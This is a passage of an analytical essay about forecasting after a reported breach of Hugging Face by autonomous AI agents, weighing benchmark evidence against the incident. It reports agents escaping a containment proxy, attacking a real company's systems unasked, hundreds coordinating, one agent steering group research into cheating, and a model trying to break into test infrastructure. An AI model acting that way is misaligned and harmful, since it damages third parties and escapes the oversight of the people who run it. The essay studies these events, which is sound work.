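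Four incidents is also a small number to extrapolate from. If incidents happen independently, a count of four is consistent with an underlying average of about one to ten over the same period. But the July agents did not act independently. About 700 of them joined one attack, which a forecaster might reasonably count as one incident or as hundreds.

### Had benchmarks already shown the skill?

The day after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone who followed the tests. Several independent benchmarks had shown that models could find flaws in real code and build exploits for them. Irregular had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found several new vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices. In UK AISI's simulated corporate network, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently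 take over the whole network, a task the institute estimated would take human experts several working days.

If so, the breach should have changed a well-informed forecaster's view only slightly. Suppose one forecaster has read the benchmark results and is 90% sure that models can carry out such an attack, while another hasn't read them and is 30% sure. If the breach has a likelihood ratio of 10, the first forecaster moves to 99% and the second to 81%.

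Epoch AI was writing with hindsight and concedes that the details would have been hard to predict, but the test results came before the breach. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, a level it defines partly by the ability to produce new remote exploits. It still ran the model behind a proxy that would contain the agents only if they found no new flaw in it.

Benchmarks mostly test skills separately, while the July agents combined them in live systems with nobody directing them. Suppose an attack has five stages and an agent manages each one 80% of the time. It completes the whole attack about 33% of the time if success at each stage is independent, and 80% of the time if the same runs succeed at every stage. Scores for the separate stages don't show which figure is closer to the truth, but a complete attack at least shows that an agent can get through all the stages in one run.

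UK AISI's network tests weaken this reply, because they already required a complete attack. But they didn't include a real company with its own monitoring, a target the agents had chosen, or any chance for separate agents to organise themselves. METR found, for example, that the agent that started the main message board handed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. That second agent then directed much of the group's research into cheating. A benchmark that runs one isolated agent at a time can't detect agents' ability to organise in this way.

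Epoch AI is therefore right about exploit skill, where the breach added little to what tests had shown, and the reply is right about undirected groups, for which there was almost no earlier evidence. Forecasts of how often agents will attack someone without being asked should also have changed, though less than if there had been no warning. UK AISI had recently described a model that was given an impossible challenge by mistake and tried to get into the test infrastructure instead, setting off a security alert.

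Even some people with inside knowledge were apparently surprised. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander thought that Roon, an OpenAI researcher, seemed "spooked". OpenAI's staff had seen both the benchmark scores and the alarm in June, but the company paused training only after the agents had broken into someone else's systems.
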